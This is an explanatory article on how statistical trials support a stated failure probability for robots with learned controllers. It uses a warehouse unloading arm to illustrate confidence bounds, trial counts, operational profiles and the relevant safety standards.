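# Statistical testing of robot safety: how trials support a stated probability of safe behaviour

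## What a statistical safety test of a robot claims

Statistical safety testing estimates how often a robot does something dangerous. Testers run the robot many times under sampled conditions, count the failures, and calculate from the count how high the true failure rate could still be. They use this method mainly for robots with controllers trained on data, because such controllers can seldom be proved safe mathematically. Suppose a warehouse arm with a trained controller unloads carts of parcels while people work beside it, taking about five minutes per cart. If testers run it on 299 carts, which takes just under 25 hours, and see no dangerous contact with a person, they can state with 95% confidence that the probability of a dangerous contact is at most 1% per cart.

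The two percentages in that statement measure different things, and the statement holds only for one definition of failure, one set of conditions and one version of the arm.

### The parts of the statement

A *trial* is one complete run of the robot on one task from one sampled starting condition. Here, that condition is one cart with its own stack of parcels and people moving around it. Papers on robot learning usually call a trial a *rollout*. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) requires a given starting state, an input that starts the run, and an outcome that is definitely a success or a failure. The trials test the *policy*, the rule (here a neural network) that turns what the arm senses into what it does. The *failure probability*, p, is the unknown chance that one trial drawn from the stated conditions ends in the defined failure.

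Testers can't observe p directly, so they calculate an *upper confidence bound*, which is the highest failure probability still compatible with the results at the chosen level of confidence. The 1% is that bound. The true value of p could be 0.9% or one in a million, since 299 trials without a failure rule out neither. Testers report only an upper limit because a user wants to know how confident to be that p lies below some value and has no interest in a lower limit, as Littlewood and Strigini (2022) point out in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. A 1% failure probability is high for this arm. Working without a break, it unloads 96 carts in an eight-hour shift, so if p were 1%, it would cause about one dangerous contact per shift.

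The 95% is the *confidence level*, which is how often the testing procedure would give a true bound if the whole test were repeated many times. The test uses 299 independent trials because that is the smallest number for which an arm with a failure probability of exactly 1% would have less than a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. For the same results, a higher confidence level means a looser bound. The same 299 trials without a failure support a bound of about 0.8% at 90% confidence and 1.5% at 99%.

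The 95% describes how reliably the test procedure avoids error, not the chance that this particular arm is below 1%. Even specialists confuse the two. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains a 95% level as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the condition holds. Suppose every arm a factory builds has a failure probability of 2%. About 2 in every 1,000 will survive 299 trials by luck, and the testers will declare each of those to be at or below 1% with 95% confidence. The procedure errs in fewer than 5% of tests, yet every arm that passed is over the limit. Calculating the probability that a given arm is below 1% requires a belief about such arms from before the test (a *prior*), which the 299 trials do not supply.

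Testers also have to define a dangerous contact before they can count any. They might define it as any touch above a stated force between a person and the arm or a parcel in its grip. A dropped parcel that hits nobody is then not a failure, and the 1% does not cover it. The definition is part of a written specification, and a robot *functions as predicted* if it stays within that specification with some minimum probability. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (Akella, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) makes this exact for a Segway that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. It writes the specification in a temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold always or eventually, and gives each run a score that is zero or higher exactly when the run satisfies the specification. For the arm, "the force on a person never exceeds the limit"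 is an *always* requirement, and "the cart ends up empty" is an *eventually* requirement. Neither requires engineers to foresee the gripper's path, so the arm can function as predicted even if its movements keep surprising them.

Ladkin illustrates the importance of test conditions with a company that sells coins for tossing and has shown by many tosses that they are fair. A customer objects that the company tossed them in summer, indoors and during business hours, whereas he plans to toss them in a beer garden on winter evenings. The time of day cannot matter. Temperature might, since it changes the size of the coin and the density of the air, and wind may well matter too. The company can only list all the conditions of its tosses that it believes matter, and claim its figure for those conditions. The arm's testers face the same limit with cart types, parcel weights, lighting and the habits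 of the people nearby.

The testers' figure also applies to only one *version* of the arm, meaning one exact state of its software, learned parameters and hardware. A policy that keeps learning during the test changes the version with every cart, so unless the testers freeze it, they will test 299 versions once each.

All the arithmetic assumes that the trials are *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that no trial influences another and all come from the same conditions. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues apply these methods to robots trained on human demonstrations. They note that testers can easily break the assumption by running trials until enough good results have come in, or by letting the light change between trials as the sun sets. They advise fixing the number of trials and the rule for sampling starting conditions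 before the first run.

### Why testers do not simply prove the arm safe

Where engineers can prove a controller safe, the proof is stronger evidence than any number of trials, because it covers every case within its assumptions. The usual method is to find a certificate, such as an invariant set, which is a set of states that the robot never leaves once inside. If no state in the set involves a collision, a robot that starts there will never collide. To find a certificate, an engineer needs a mathematical model of the surroundings and a policy simple enough to analyse, and Vincent and colleagues note that existing methods put strict limits on both. Those methods also mostly assume surroundings that are deterministic or that vary only within known bounds. The arm's policy is a large network acting on camera images. A proof about it would need a model of how every possible stack of parcels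 and every passing worker turns into pixels, and the testers have no such model. Akella and colleagues say that controllers designed from the outset to satisfy a specification also become progressively harder, and perhaps impossible, to develop as systems grow more complex.

The bounds that Vincent and colleagues use require no knowledge of the policy, the training data, the hardware or the physics, and they do not loosen as the number of pixels or joints grows. A run of 299 trials without a failure supports the same bound for a toy with one motor as for a humanoid. But a tight bound takes many trials. Vincent and colleagues report that robotics researchers commonly judge a policy on fewer than 50. Even 50 trials without a failure support only an upper bound of 5.8% on the probability of failure, at 95% confidence.

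Formal proof works well on conventional software with written requirements. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), which favours proof over statistics, describes a 2018 blind trial on six automotive functions in which the organisers had planted 48 errors. Human review, a commercial design-checking tool and a formal proof tool each found all 48. The proof tool, which Tudor's company makes, also found an error that nobody had planted, and was 60 to 80% faster. In the warehouse, a stop function that cuts the arm's motors when someone crosses a light barrier would be a good candidate for proof.

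A system can still fail after its software has been proved to meet its requirements. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, consider proofs essential for exceptionally reliable software, but point out that the processor may still have faults and that heat or damp may make the hardware fail occasionally. The requirements can also be wrong. Daniels and Tudor describe the Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, in part because its software held back the ground spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear struts registered weight, as its requirements demanded. That software would have passed both a proof of conformity and a statistical test that counted only departures from the requirements.

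### Whether software can have a failure probability

Some engineers think that statistical safety testing rests on a confusion. A failure rate makes sense for a motor, because metal fatigues and bearings wear, but software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the first day, and the same program in the same state gives the same answer to the same input. Daniels and Tudor would therefore rate the reliability of a piece of software as either 1 or 0.

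Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, stated and answered this objection in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They accepted that software is "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification". But a program's surroundings supply its inputs at random, and the program gives wrong answers for some of those inputs, so its errors also occur at random. If each input has the same chance p of producing an error, the number of errors in n inputs follows the binomial distribution, which also governs the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

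In Ladkin and Littlewood's definition, a program's output for a given input is either always correct or always incorrect, and a distribution fixes how often each input occurs. The failure probability is the chance that the program gets wrong an input drawn from that distribution. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) represents the inputs as balls in an urn, with more balls for more frequent inputs. Each ball is labelled with an input and is white if the program handles that input correctly, black if it does not. The colours never change, but if 100 of 10,000 balls are black, a random draw has a 1% chance of failure.

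The probability of failure, p, therefore depends on the robot's environment as well as its software. Suppose the arm fails on every cart with a long parcel overhanging its left edge, and on no others. If one cart in 1,000 arrives like that, p is 0.1%. At a site where one in 20 does, the same arm has a p of 5%. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a posting to a mailing list on system safety, made a similar point to Tudor, who agreed that the environment is random but not that the software is. Littlewood then offered to speak of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair", which seems the right way to put it.

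A deterministic system can still be unpredictable. Ladkin and colleagues imagine a robot hand that tosses a die in a closed room. Someone with a recording of the release and enough computing power can work out which face will land uppermost, but a spectator without the recording can do no better than assign each face a probability of one in six. Like the spectator, the arm's engineers cannot predict which carts the network will get wrong, even though they have all its parameters. Some learned policies are not deterministic, so the objection does not apply to them. The diffusion policy that Vincent and colleagues tested on hardware generates its movements from random noise, so the same camera image can lead to different movements.

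Statistical testing has already been used to support a safety claim. The software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and Littlewood and Strigini report that testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Reactor protection suits the method unusually well, since a year may pass between demands and one can hardly influence the next. Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on proof and on the development rules of civil aviation. They cite nearly 30 years in which no airliner loss in passenger service has come from software that followed those rules but failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply, fairly, that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument, made without the calculations. Both sides agree that no test before entry into service can establish the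 failure rates that airliners need.

The critics' remaining objection is about practice, and it is strong. The figures hold only if p stays the same from trial to trial, and Daniels and Tudor show how easily it may change. A program with a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. A program that mishandles leap days, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

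Littlewood and Strigini call the second case a textbook mistake, because a tester who wants to make a claim about all dates has to sample all dates. Ladkin objects to the counter example because Daniels and Tudor never defined a trial. A proper trial starts from a known state, and this program carries its state over from run to run. Both answers are right, but they don't help much if people misuse the method without knowing it. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has a table of how many failure-free demands support which failure probability (300 for 1% at 95% confidence). Ladkin and Littlewood have heard from assessors that a sizeable number of developers want to just put their operating records into the table and declare the software good enough, which generally won't work. Ladkin rejects nearly everything else in Daniels and Tudor's paper but agrees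 with them about this.

Careful developers can go wrong too, because they may not know what their program's inputs are. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that it had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. The problem is worse for a policy that acts on camera images because, as Vincent and colleagues observe, human intuition is often a poor guide to which changes in the surroundings will harm its performance.

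## Stating the failure, the conditions and the target rate

Before the first trial, the testers of the warehouse arm should write down what counts as a failure, the unit they will count in, the conditions the arm will meet and the highest failure probability they can accept. If they leave any of these open, they will have to decide it after seeing the results, when it is tempting to record a hard knock as a light touch or to dismiss a trial with an awkward cart as unrepresentative.

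### What counts as a failure

Researchers who train robots usually report how often the robot completes its task, but a safety tester learns little from that figure. A robot arm can empty a cart of parcels and strike a worker's hand on the way, or freeze with half the parcels still in place and hurt nobody. Suppose policy A empties 990 of 1,000 carts and hits someone five times, while policy B empties 900 and hits nobody. Policy B is safer to stand beside, even though it empties fewer carts. An arm that never moved would have a perfect safety record, so testers need to report both how often the robot completes its task and how often it hits someone.

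Task failures can still affect safety. When the arm jams, a worker clearing the cart reaches into the space where the arm moves. Frequent jams therefore create more chances for an injury, even if the jams themselves are harmless.

In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, Littlewood and Strigini treat safety as reliability against failures with particularly serious consequences. The same statistics therefore apply to safety and reliability, with a separate target for each class of failure. For a telephone exchange, they would accept a modest target for losing single calls but want a strict one for losing the whole exchange, which would also block emergency calls.

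Contact above a force limit is a better failure to count than injury. It comes earlier in the same chain of events, and a sensor can measure it. Whether a blow injures someone depends partly on luck, and nobody should plan a test that relies on injuries to reveal failures. If testers set the limit too high, they will record some injuries as successes. The limit for the arm here is 100 newtons, chosen only for illustration. Real limits differ between parts of the body.

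A definition of failure that covers only the arm and the parcels in its grip leaves out a parcel that slips out and lands on someone's foot. A trial should also count as a failure if an attendant presses the emergency stop just before a collision, because only the attendant's action prevented contact.

Designers of machine controls already work to this standard of precision. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, specifies a safety function for a paper-cutting machine that runs only while the operator holds down two controls. If the operator releases either control, the blade and press beam must stop within 250 milliseconds, and springs must then return them to the top. An observer with a timer could check whether that happened.

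### Choosing the unit

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a failure rate per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure per demand for a protective system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. If the work has a natural length, the measure can be the probability of completing a whole mission without failure. Aircraft controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour.

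The aim is to choose a unit in which the chance of failure stays roughly constant. For the arm, that is probably the cart, because each cart brings a new stack of parcels and a new start. But a safety manager may want a figure per shift, and most standards use hours. The table converts a failure probability of 1% per cart to other units, assuming the arm handles 12 carts an hour without a break.

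| Unit | Assumption | Dangerous contacts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Cart | Five minutes each | 0.01 |
| Running hour | 12 carts | 0.12 |
| Eight-hour shift | 96 carts | 0.96 |
| Year | 250 shifts, 24,000 carts | 240 |
| Entry by a person | Someone steps within reach on one cart in four | 0.04 |

These are averages. Some shifts will have two or three contacts, so when the expected number is 0.96 per shift, the chance of at least one is lower than 96%. It is 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or 62%.

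Hours also need a definition. If the arm spends half of each shift waiting for carts, 0.12 contacts per running hour is 0.06 per shift hour, so the same arm looks twice as safe. The figure per entry counts each time someone steps within the arm's reach as a demand, and assumes that contacts happen only then. It is the most useful figure for comparing sites. At a site where someone steps in on every cart, the same arm would have a failure probability of about 4% per cart, provided people step in the same way.

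### Building the operational profile

The *operational profile* lists the situations the robot will meet in use and how often each occurs. Testers draw their trials from it, so an error in the profile carries over into the result. Littlewood and Strigini warn in their guidelines that such errors can in theory make an estimate wrong by any amount. Some authors think the errors that occur in practice usually do little harm, but Littlewood and Strigini say there is too little experience to know in advance which approximations are safe.

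If a similar product is already in use, testers can record what happens to it. Otherwise they must assemble the profile from other evidence. For the arm, they would start with the warehouse's logs, which might give the type and arrival time of every cart and the weight and size of every parcel. The logs are unlikely to show how people stacked the parcels, how bright the bay was or who walked past. The testers need a site survey to record those details, with cameras over the bay for several weeks, including nights and the busiest season.

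They then have to combine the two sources while preserving the correlations between them. Suppose 20% of carts are heavy and the bay is crowded for 20% of carts. Testers who draw weight and crowding separately will get a heavy cart in a crowded bay in 4% of trials. If the heavy carts all arrive during the morning rush, when the bay is crowded, the true figure is 20%. The simplest remedy is to draw whole recorded episodes, each with a cart and everything people did around it during the next five minutes.

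A survey can also miss rare conditions. If one cart in 1,000 has a long parcel overhanging its edge, a survey of 500 carts has a 61% chance of including no such cart. The people who load the carts probably know about these parcels, so the testers should ask them and add what they report to the profile with an estimated frequency.

People are the hardest part to represent. A well-understood physical process can be simulated accurately, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a new business system leads its users to do things its designers never imagined. Workers beside a robot arm will do the same. Once they trust it, they may start reaching past it for a parcel, and a survey done before the arm was installed won't include that movement.

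Developing a profile takes moderate effort. The guidelines cite John Musa, who applied statistical testing to telephone software at AT&T and put the effort at between one person-week and one person-year. For a project with ten developers over 18 months, it took about two person-months on average. Musa was describing software, and a robot's profile may well take more work because it involves installing cameras and classifying movements.

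No party should set the profile alone. The site's operator has the data but may not know which conditions cause a neural network to make errors. The developers know more about those conditions but have a reason to omit them. A sensible arrangement is that the operator supplies the data, the developers may add conditions but not remove any, and a tester independent of both approves the profile and freezes it before the first trial. The developers should not see the carts drawn for the test, because they could train the policy on them.

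### Choosing the target rate

The target rate could come from the record of people doing the same job. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that human surgeons fail often enough for even a moderately dependable surgical robot to reduce the risk in many cases. The comparison is harder for the arm because accident books record injuries, not knocks above 100 newtons, and because a person unloading a cart mainly endangers their own back, while the arm endangers other people. To get a usable baseline, someone would have to watch people unload carts and count contacts by the definition used for the arm.

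A tolerable risk is a better starting point. Someone with the authority decides how many dangerous events are acceptable over a stated period, and the testers divide that number by the number of carts to get a rate for each cart. Civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours is less strict than it sounds when applied to a whole fleet. The 1993 paper cites a calculation that, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, this limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single system, and each aircraft has many systems.

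Suppose the warehouse will accept one dangerous contact a year from its arm (again an invented figure). If the arm handles 24,000 carts a year, the target rate is one dangerous contact per 24,000 carts. At that rate, a company with 50 such arms would have about one dangerous contact a week, so it should set its target for the whole fleet.

The policy does not have to meet that target by itself. Littlewood and Strigini describe a designer dividing a budget of acceptable unreliability among a system's components. If the arm's light-barrier stop function prevents all but one in 240 of the contacts the policy would otherwise cause, the policy can have a failure probability of 1% per cart, because 0.01 × 1/240 = 1/24,000. This multiplication works only if the stop function is no more likely to fail on carts where the policy fails than on other carts. The one in 240 must also include contacts that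 occur because the arm stops too late.

The guidelines also require each component's target to be verifiable as well as achievable. The 1% target is verifiable because the 299 trials without a failure that it requires take about 25 hours.

### Rates in the safety standards

A standard can also supply a target, though usually for the stop function rather than the policy. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, has five *performance levels*, from a to e. IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Both give numerical bands for the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour. In the table, the performance level figures come from Hauke and colleagues, and the last column converts the hours into carts.

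| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 61508 | Carts per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none | 120,000 to 1.2 million |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | SIL 1 | 1.2 to 4 million |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | SIL 1 | 4 to 12 million |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | SIL 2 | 12 to 120 million |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | SIL 3 | 120 million to 1.2 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | SIL 4 | 1.2 to 12 billion |

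IEC 61508 has a second set of bands for protective systems that rarely have to act. At SIL 1, such a system fails on 1 to 10% of demands, and at SIL 4, on 0.001 to 0.01%. These bands do not apply to the arm's stop function, because workers cross the light barrier several times a shift. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the same German insurers, puts the dividing line between rare and frequent demands at one a year.

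Designers choose the performance level by judging how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. For the paper cutter, Hauke and colleagues assume a serious injury, exposure more than once every 15 minutes and almost no chance of escape, which requires level e. At the warehouse, someone steps within the arm's reach about every 20 minutes. With the same severity and no chance of escape, the stop function would need level d, as long as each visit is short. Because the level depends on how often and how long people are exposed, the site survey affects this target too.

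An arm with a failure probability of 1% per cart has 0.12 dangerous contacts an hour, 1,200 times the upper limit of the weakest band. This rate does not by itself violate the standard, because the bands apply to the parts of the control system that carry out safety functions, and a policy that only moves parcels is not one of them.

Engineers calculate these figures from how long the components last, how many channels the design has, how many faults its self-checks catch and how likely one cause is to disable both channels. Running the machine and counting failures instead would take some 30,000 hours without a failure even for level a. Engineers add the parts' failure rates to get the rate for the whole safety function. If a light barrier, a logic unit and a motor switch each have 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, each qualifies for level d, but their total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the stop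 function gets only level c.

This sum excludes programming errors, which ISO 13849-1 addresses through requirements for how developers write safety-related software. The requirements include reviews and tests at each stage and become stricter at higher levels. DGUV notes that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, begins to fill that gap. As Hauke and colleagues explain, it classifies a learned component by its influence on safety. If the arm relied on its own camera network to detect people, the network would be part of the safety function and fall into the most demanding category. If a separate light barrier detects people, the policy has at most an indirect influence, for example by causing jams that bring more people across the barrier. The scheme allows a component to keep learning in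 use only if designers have ruled out any effect on safety. A specification with actual requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, was due at the end of 2026 at the earliest.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was published in a new edition in 2025. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for the companies that build robots into a workplace. The standard requires a risk assessment and protective functions of stated reliability, such as emergency stops and speed limits. Part 2 now includes the limits on contact force and pressure for robots working beside people, which used to be in a separate document. The standard does not appear to require any statistical test of a learned policy, though a manufacturer should check the full text before relying on that.

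Robots that balance on legs need different rules because they fall over when their power is cut, which is the usual way to make a machine safe. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were drafting a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, with publication planned for about May 2028. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

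Legged robots now have a test standard, according to *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026), a Russian trade-press report of 1 September. It covers movement on stairs, on slopes and over obstacles. By that account it is a performance standard, so a robot could do well in the tests and still be dangerous to people nearby.

None of these standards is known to require statistical testing of a learned policy. IEC 61508 comes closest with its table of failure-free demands, but it includes this as one of several methods. So the arm's testers have to choose their own target and justify it.

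### A written claim for the arm

The claim below uses the 1% target and invented site details. It covers only the policy, so the testers disconnect the stop function and use dummies instead of workers.

> This claim applies to the unloading arm with policy version 4.2, gripper B and the camera settings on file. The policy does not learn during the test. A trial begins when a full cart locks into the bay and ends when the arm reports the cart empty, or after ten minutes. The light-barrier stop is off, and dummies with force sensors follow paths recorded from workers. A trial fails if the arm, or a parcel that it is holding, has dropped or has knocked loose, strikes a dummy with more than 100 newtons. It also fails if an attendant stops the arm to prevent a collision. Parcels left in the cart are recorded separately and do not count as failures. An independent tester draws each trial at random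 from a profile of conditions in Hall 3, which is fixed before the first trial. The profile combines twelve months of cart logs with a six-week survey. It includes three types of cart, parcels up to 25 kilograms, day and night lighting, and a person stepping within the arm's reach on one cart in four. The claim does not extend to other halls, heavier parcels or more than two people within reach. The test consists of 299 trials. If none fails, the testers will state with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 1% per cart, for this version under these conditions. If any trial fails, they will not make this claim.

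## Calculating how many trials are needed

The number of trials depends on the failure probability that the testers want to rule out and the risk they will accept of passing a robot that fails more often than that. The written claim for the warehouse arm uses 1% for the first and 5% for the second, which requires 299 trials.

### Tests that allow no failures

An arm with failure probability p gets through one trial safely with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, these chances multiply, so it gets through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An arm that fails on 1% of carts gets through ten carts without a failure 90% of the time and through 100 carts 37% of the time. A *zero-failure test* passes the arm only if every trial succeeds. To keep the chance of passing such an arm at or below a chosen risk α, the testers need the smallest n for which

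(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

For p = 1% and α = 5%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the test needs 299 trials. Any arm with a failure rate above 1% is even less likely to pass, so the 5% limit holds for it too.

At 95% confidence, the number of failure-free trials needed, n, is about 3/p when p is small, because ln(1 − p) is then close to −p and ln 0.05 is close to −3. For p = 1%, this gives 300 trials. The 3 becomes 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. The table gives the exact numbers.

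| Failure probability to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Each step down the table multiplies the number of trials by about ten. At five minutes a cart, the arm needs 2.5 hours, 25 hours and 250 hours (31 eight-hour shifts) to run the trials in the 95% column. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials. Going from 95% to 99% takes about half as many again, and 99.9% confidence in the 1% claim takes only 688 trials.

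### What a short test supports

Solving the same equation for p gives 1 − α^(1/n) as the upper confidence bound after n trials without a failure. With n = 50 and α = 5%, this is the 5.8% already mentioned, a failure rate at which the arm would hit someone five or six times in a shift.

Many published tests use far fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands that learn to handle objects. Of the 89 that reported experiments on a real robot, 19 never stated how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that gave a number for each task or condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15. At 95% confidence, the failure probability could still be as high as 26% after 10 trials without a failure, and 18% after 15.

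Abuelsamen proposes about 100 real trials for each task and condition, which is enough to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points. That is a sensible standard for judging how often a hand can turn a cube over, but it is weak evidence of safety. Even if none of the 100 trials involves a dangerous contact, the true rate of dangerous contact could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

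Testers who use statistical software should ask for a *one-sided* bound. The usual default is a two-sided 95% interval, which divides the 5% risk between an upper and a lower limit. For 299 trials without a failure, the interval's upper limit is 1.2%, so a tester who did not notice the difference would conclude that the arm had missed its target.

### Allowing a few failures

If one of the 299 trials fails, the testers cannot claim 1%, but their results still support a weaker claim. They can calculate it with the *Clopper-Pearson bound*, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. For any supposed failure probability p, the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in n trials is

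Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n trials fail. This chance falls as p rises. The upper bound is the p at which it has fallen to 5%, because with any higher p, so few failures would be too unlikely. With k = 0 only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, and the result is the zero-failure formula again.

A spreadsheet can calculate the bound for k failures in n trials as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing policies whose vendors keep the inner workings secret, uses this formula. At 95% confidence, one failure in 299 trials gives a bound of 1.6%, and two failures give 2.1%.

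The formula that many people learn first, the observed failure rate plus a margin based on the bell curve, is dangerous here. For one failure in 299 trials it gives a limit of 0.9%, so the arm would pass. With no failures it gives a limit of zero, even after only three trials. GS and colleagues reject it for safety claims because it is unreliable when failure probabilities are near zero.

If the arm fails once, the testers need 473 trials in total to support the 1% claim. An arm with a failure probability of exactly 1% has a 0.9% chance of no failures in 473 trials and a 4.1% chance of exactly one, so its chance of at most one failure is just under 5%. If the arm fails twice, the testers need 628 trials.

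As the number of failures grows, the observed failure rate can come closer to the limit. GS and colleagues list the trials needed to certify a limit of 5% at 90% confidence. With no failures, 45 trials are enough. Ten failures require 306 trials, an observed rate of 3.3%, and 50 failures require 1,202 trials, an observed rate of 4.2%.

The testers must choose how many failures to allow before they start. Suppose they plan 299 trials without a failure, see one, and then run another 174 so they can report a 473-trial test with one failure. An arm with a failure probability of 1% now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

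### The risk of rejecting a good arm

The calculations so far limit the chance that an unsafe arm passes the test and endangers the people beside it, but the manufacturer also worries that a safe arm will fail. An arm that fails on one cart in 1,000 has a tenth of the failure rate the claim allows. Its chance of getting through 299 carts without a failure is 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%, so it fails the test about 26% of the time. Statisticians call the risk of failing a good product the *producer's risk* and the risk of passing a bad one the *consumer's risk*.

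Allowing more failures in a longer test lowers the producer's risk without raising the consumer's risk. Passing any test in the table below supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 1%.

| Failures allowed | Trials | Running time | Chance of rejecting an arm that fails once in 1,000 carts | Chance of rejecting an arm that fails once in 200 carts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
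| 0 | 299 | 25 hours | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 473 | 39 hours | 8% | 68% |
| 2 | 628 | 52 hours | 3% | 61% |
| 3 | 773 | 64 hours | 1% | 54% |

For the arm that fails once in 1,000 carts, the 473-trial test looks worthwhile. It takes 14 or 15 extra hours and removes two-thirds of the risk of a rejection, which might mean weeks of retraining for the manufacturer. The arm that fails once in 200 carts has a failure rate of half the 1% limit, but it will probably be rejected even if the test allows three failures. Its manufacturer would do better to improve it first or settle for a looser claim.

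To have a 95% chance of passing the 299-trial test, an arm must fail no more than about once in 5,800 carts, a rate 58 times lower than the claimed limit. The factor is about the same for any zero-failure test at 95% confidence. A manufacturer therefore needs a rough estimate of the arm's true failure probability before agreeing to a test, and should get it from separate development trials.

A manufacturer whose arm fails the test may want to test the same version again. An arm with a failure probability of 1% has a 14% chance of passing the 299-trial test at least once in three attempts. The testers should therefore report every attempt.

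### Several claims from one test

The warehouse uses three types of cart, and its manager may want to make the 1% claim for each type separately. If the testers allow a 5% risk of error on each claim, the risk that at least one of the three is wrong could be as high as 15%. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted risk by the number of claims. With a 1.67% risk for each type, the zero-failure formula gives 408 trials per type, or 1,224 in all, which would take 102 hours.

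GS and colleagues apply this correction to policies they test under nine combinations of noise in the robot's sensing and movement. In one simulated task, a policy failed on 4.64% of runs under one combination, below the permitted 5%. The corrected upper bound on its failure rate was 5.14%, so the policy was not certified for that combination.

*A particle swarm optimization with a reduced-subspace trust-region safeguard for contact-rich controller tuning* (2026) goes further and divides a 5% risk of error by 256. It uses Clopper-Pearson bounds to decide whether a newly tuned controller should replace an older one, after testing both on the same simulated scenarios. With the risk divided this way, 512 scenarios without a failure support an upper bound of 1.7% on the failure probability, compared with 0.6% for a single claim at 95% confidence.

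### Confidence and tightness

A bound can be true but of little use, such as "the arm fails on at most 100% of carts". Vincent and colleagues therefore distinguish a bound's confidence level from its *tightness*, which is how close it tends to be to the true value. They measure tightness by *expected shortage*, the average amount by which a lower bound on the probability of success falls below the true probability. For the arm, this is the average amount by which the upper bound on the probability of failure exceeds the true probability.

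Suppose the arm's true failure rate is one in 1,000 carts. Over many tests of 299 trials, the Clopper-Pearson bound would average about 1.2%, which is 1.1 percentage points above the true rate. With 2,995 trials, the average excess would be about 0.16 points.

Nobody knows the true value in advance, so Vincent and colleagues calculate the largest expected shortage over all possible values. With 50 trials, as in their hardware tests in new settings, it is 11.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. Their published software calculates any one of confidence, tightness and number of trials from the other two. Testers can use it to check beforehand whether the number of trials they can run will give a useful result.

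They also use a tighter bound than Clopper-Pearson, which is often more cautious than necessary. Failures come in whole numbers, so after 50 trials a Clopper-Pearson bound can take only 51 values, the lowest of which is 5.8%. If the arm's true failure probability is 5%, every possible result gives a bound above the true value. The bound is then correct 100% of the time instead of the 95% the testers asked for, which makes it looser than it needs to be.

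The alternative is a *randomised bound*, long known to statisticians but seldom used. The testers draw a random number U between 0 and 1, add it to the number of successes and solve a similar equation for the total. Setting U to zero gives the Clopper-Pearson bound. For a test without failures, the upper bound on the failure probability works out as

1 − (α / (1 − U))^(1/n).

After 50 trials without a failure, U = 0.5 gives a bound of 4.5%, and U = 0.9 gives 1.4%. Over many tests, the bound holds exactly 95% of the time, and no other bound with 95% confidence has a smaller expected shortage.

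Vincent and colleagues checked it in simulation on five tasks, such as lifting a cube and hanging up a tool. For each task they calculated 100 bounds, each from 40 trials. Depending on the task, 90 to 97% of the bounds were true, close to the intended 95%. The plain success rates from the same trials overstated the policy's performance about half the time, as expected of an unbiased estimate.

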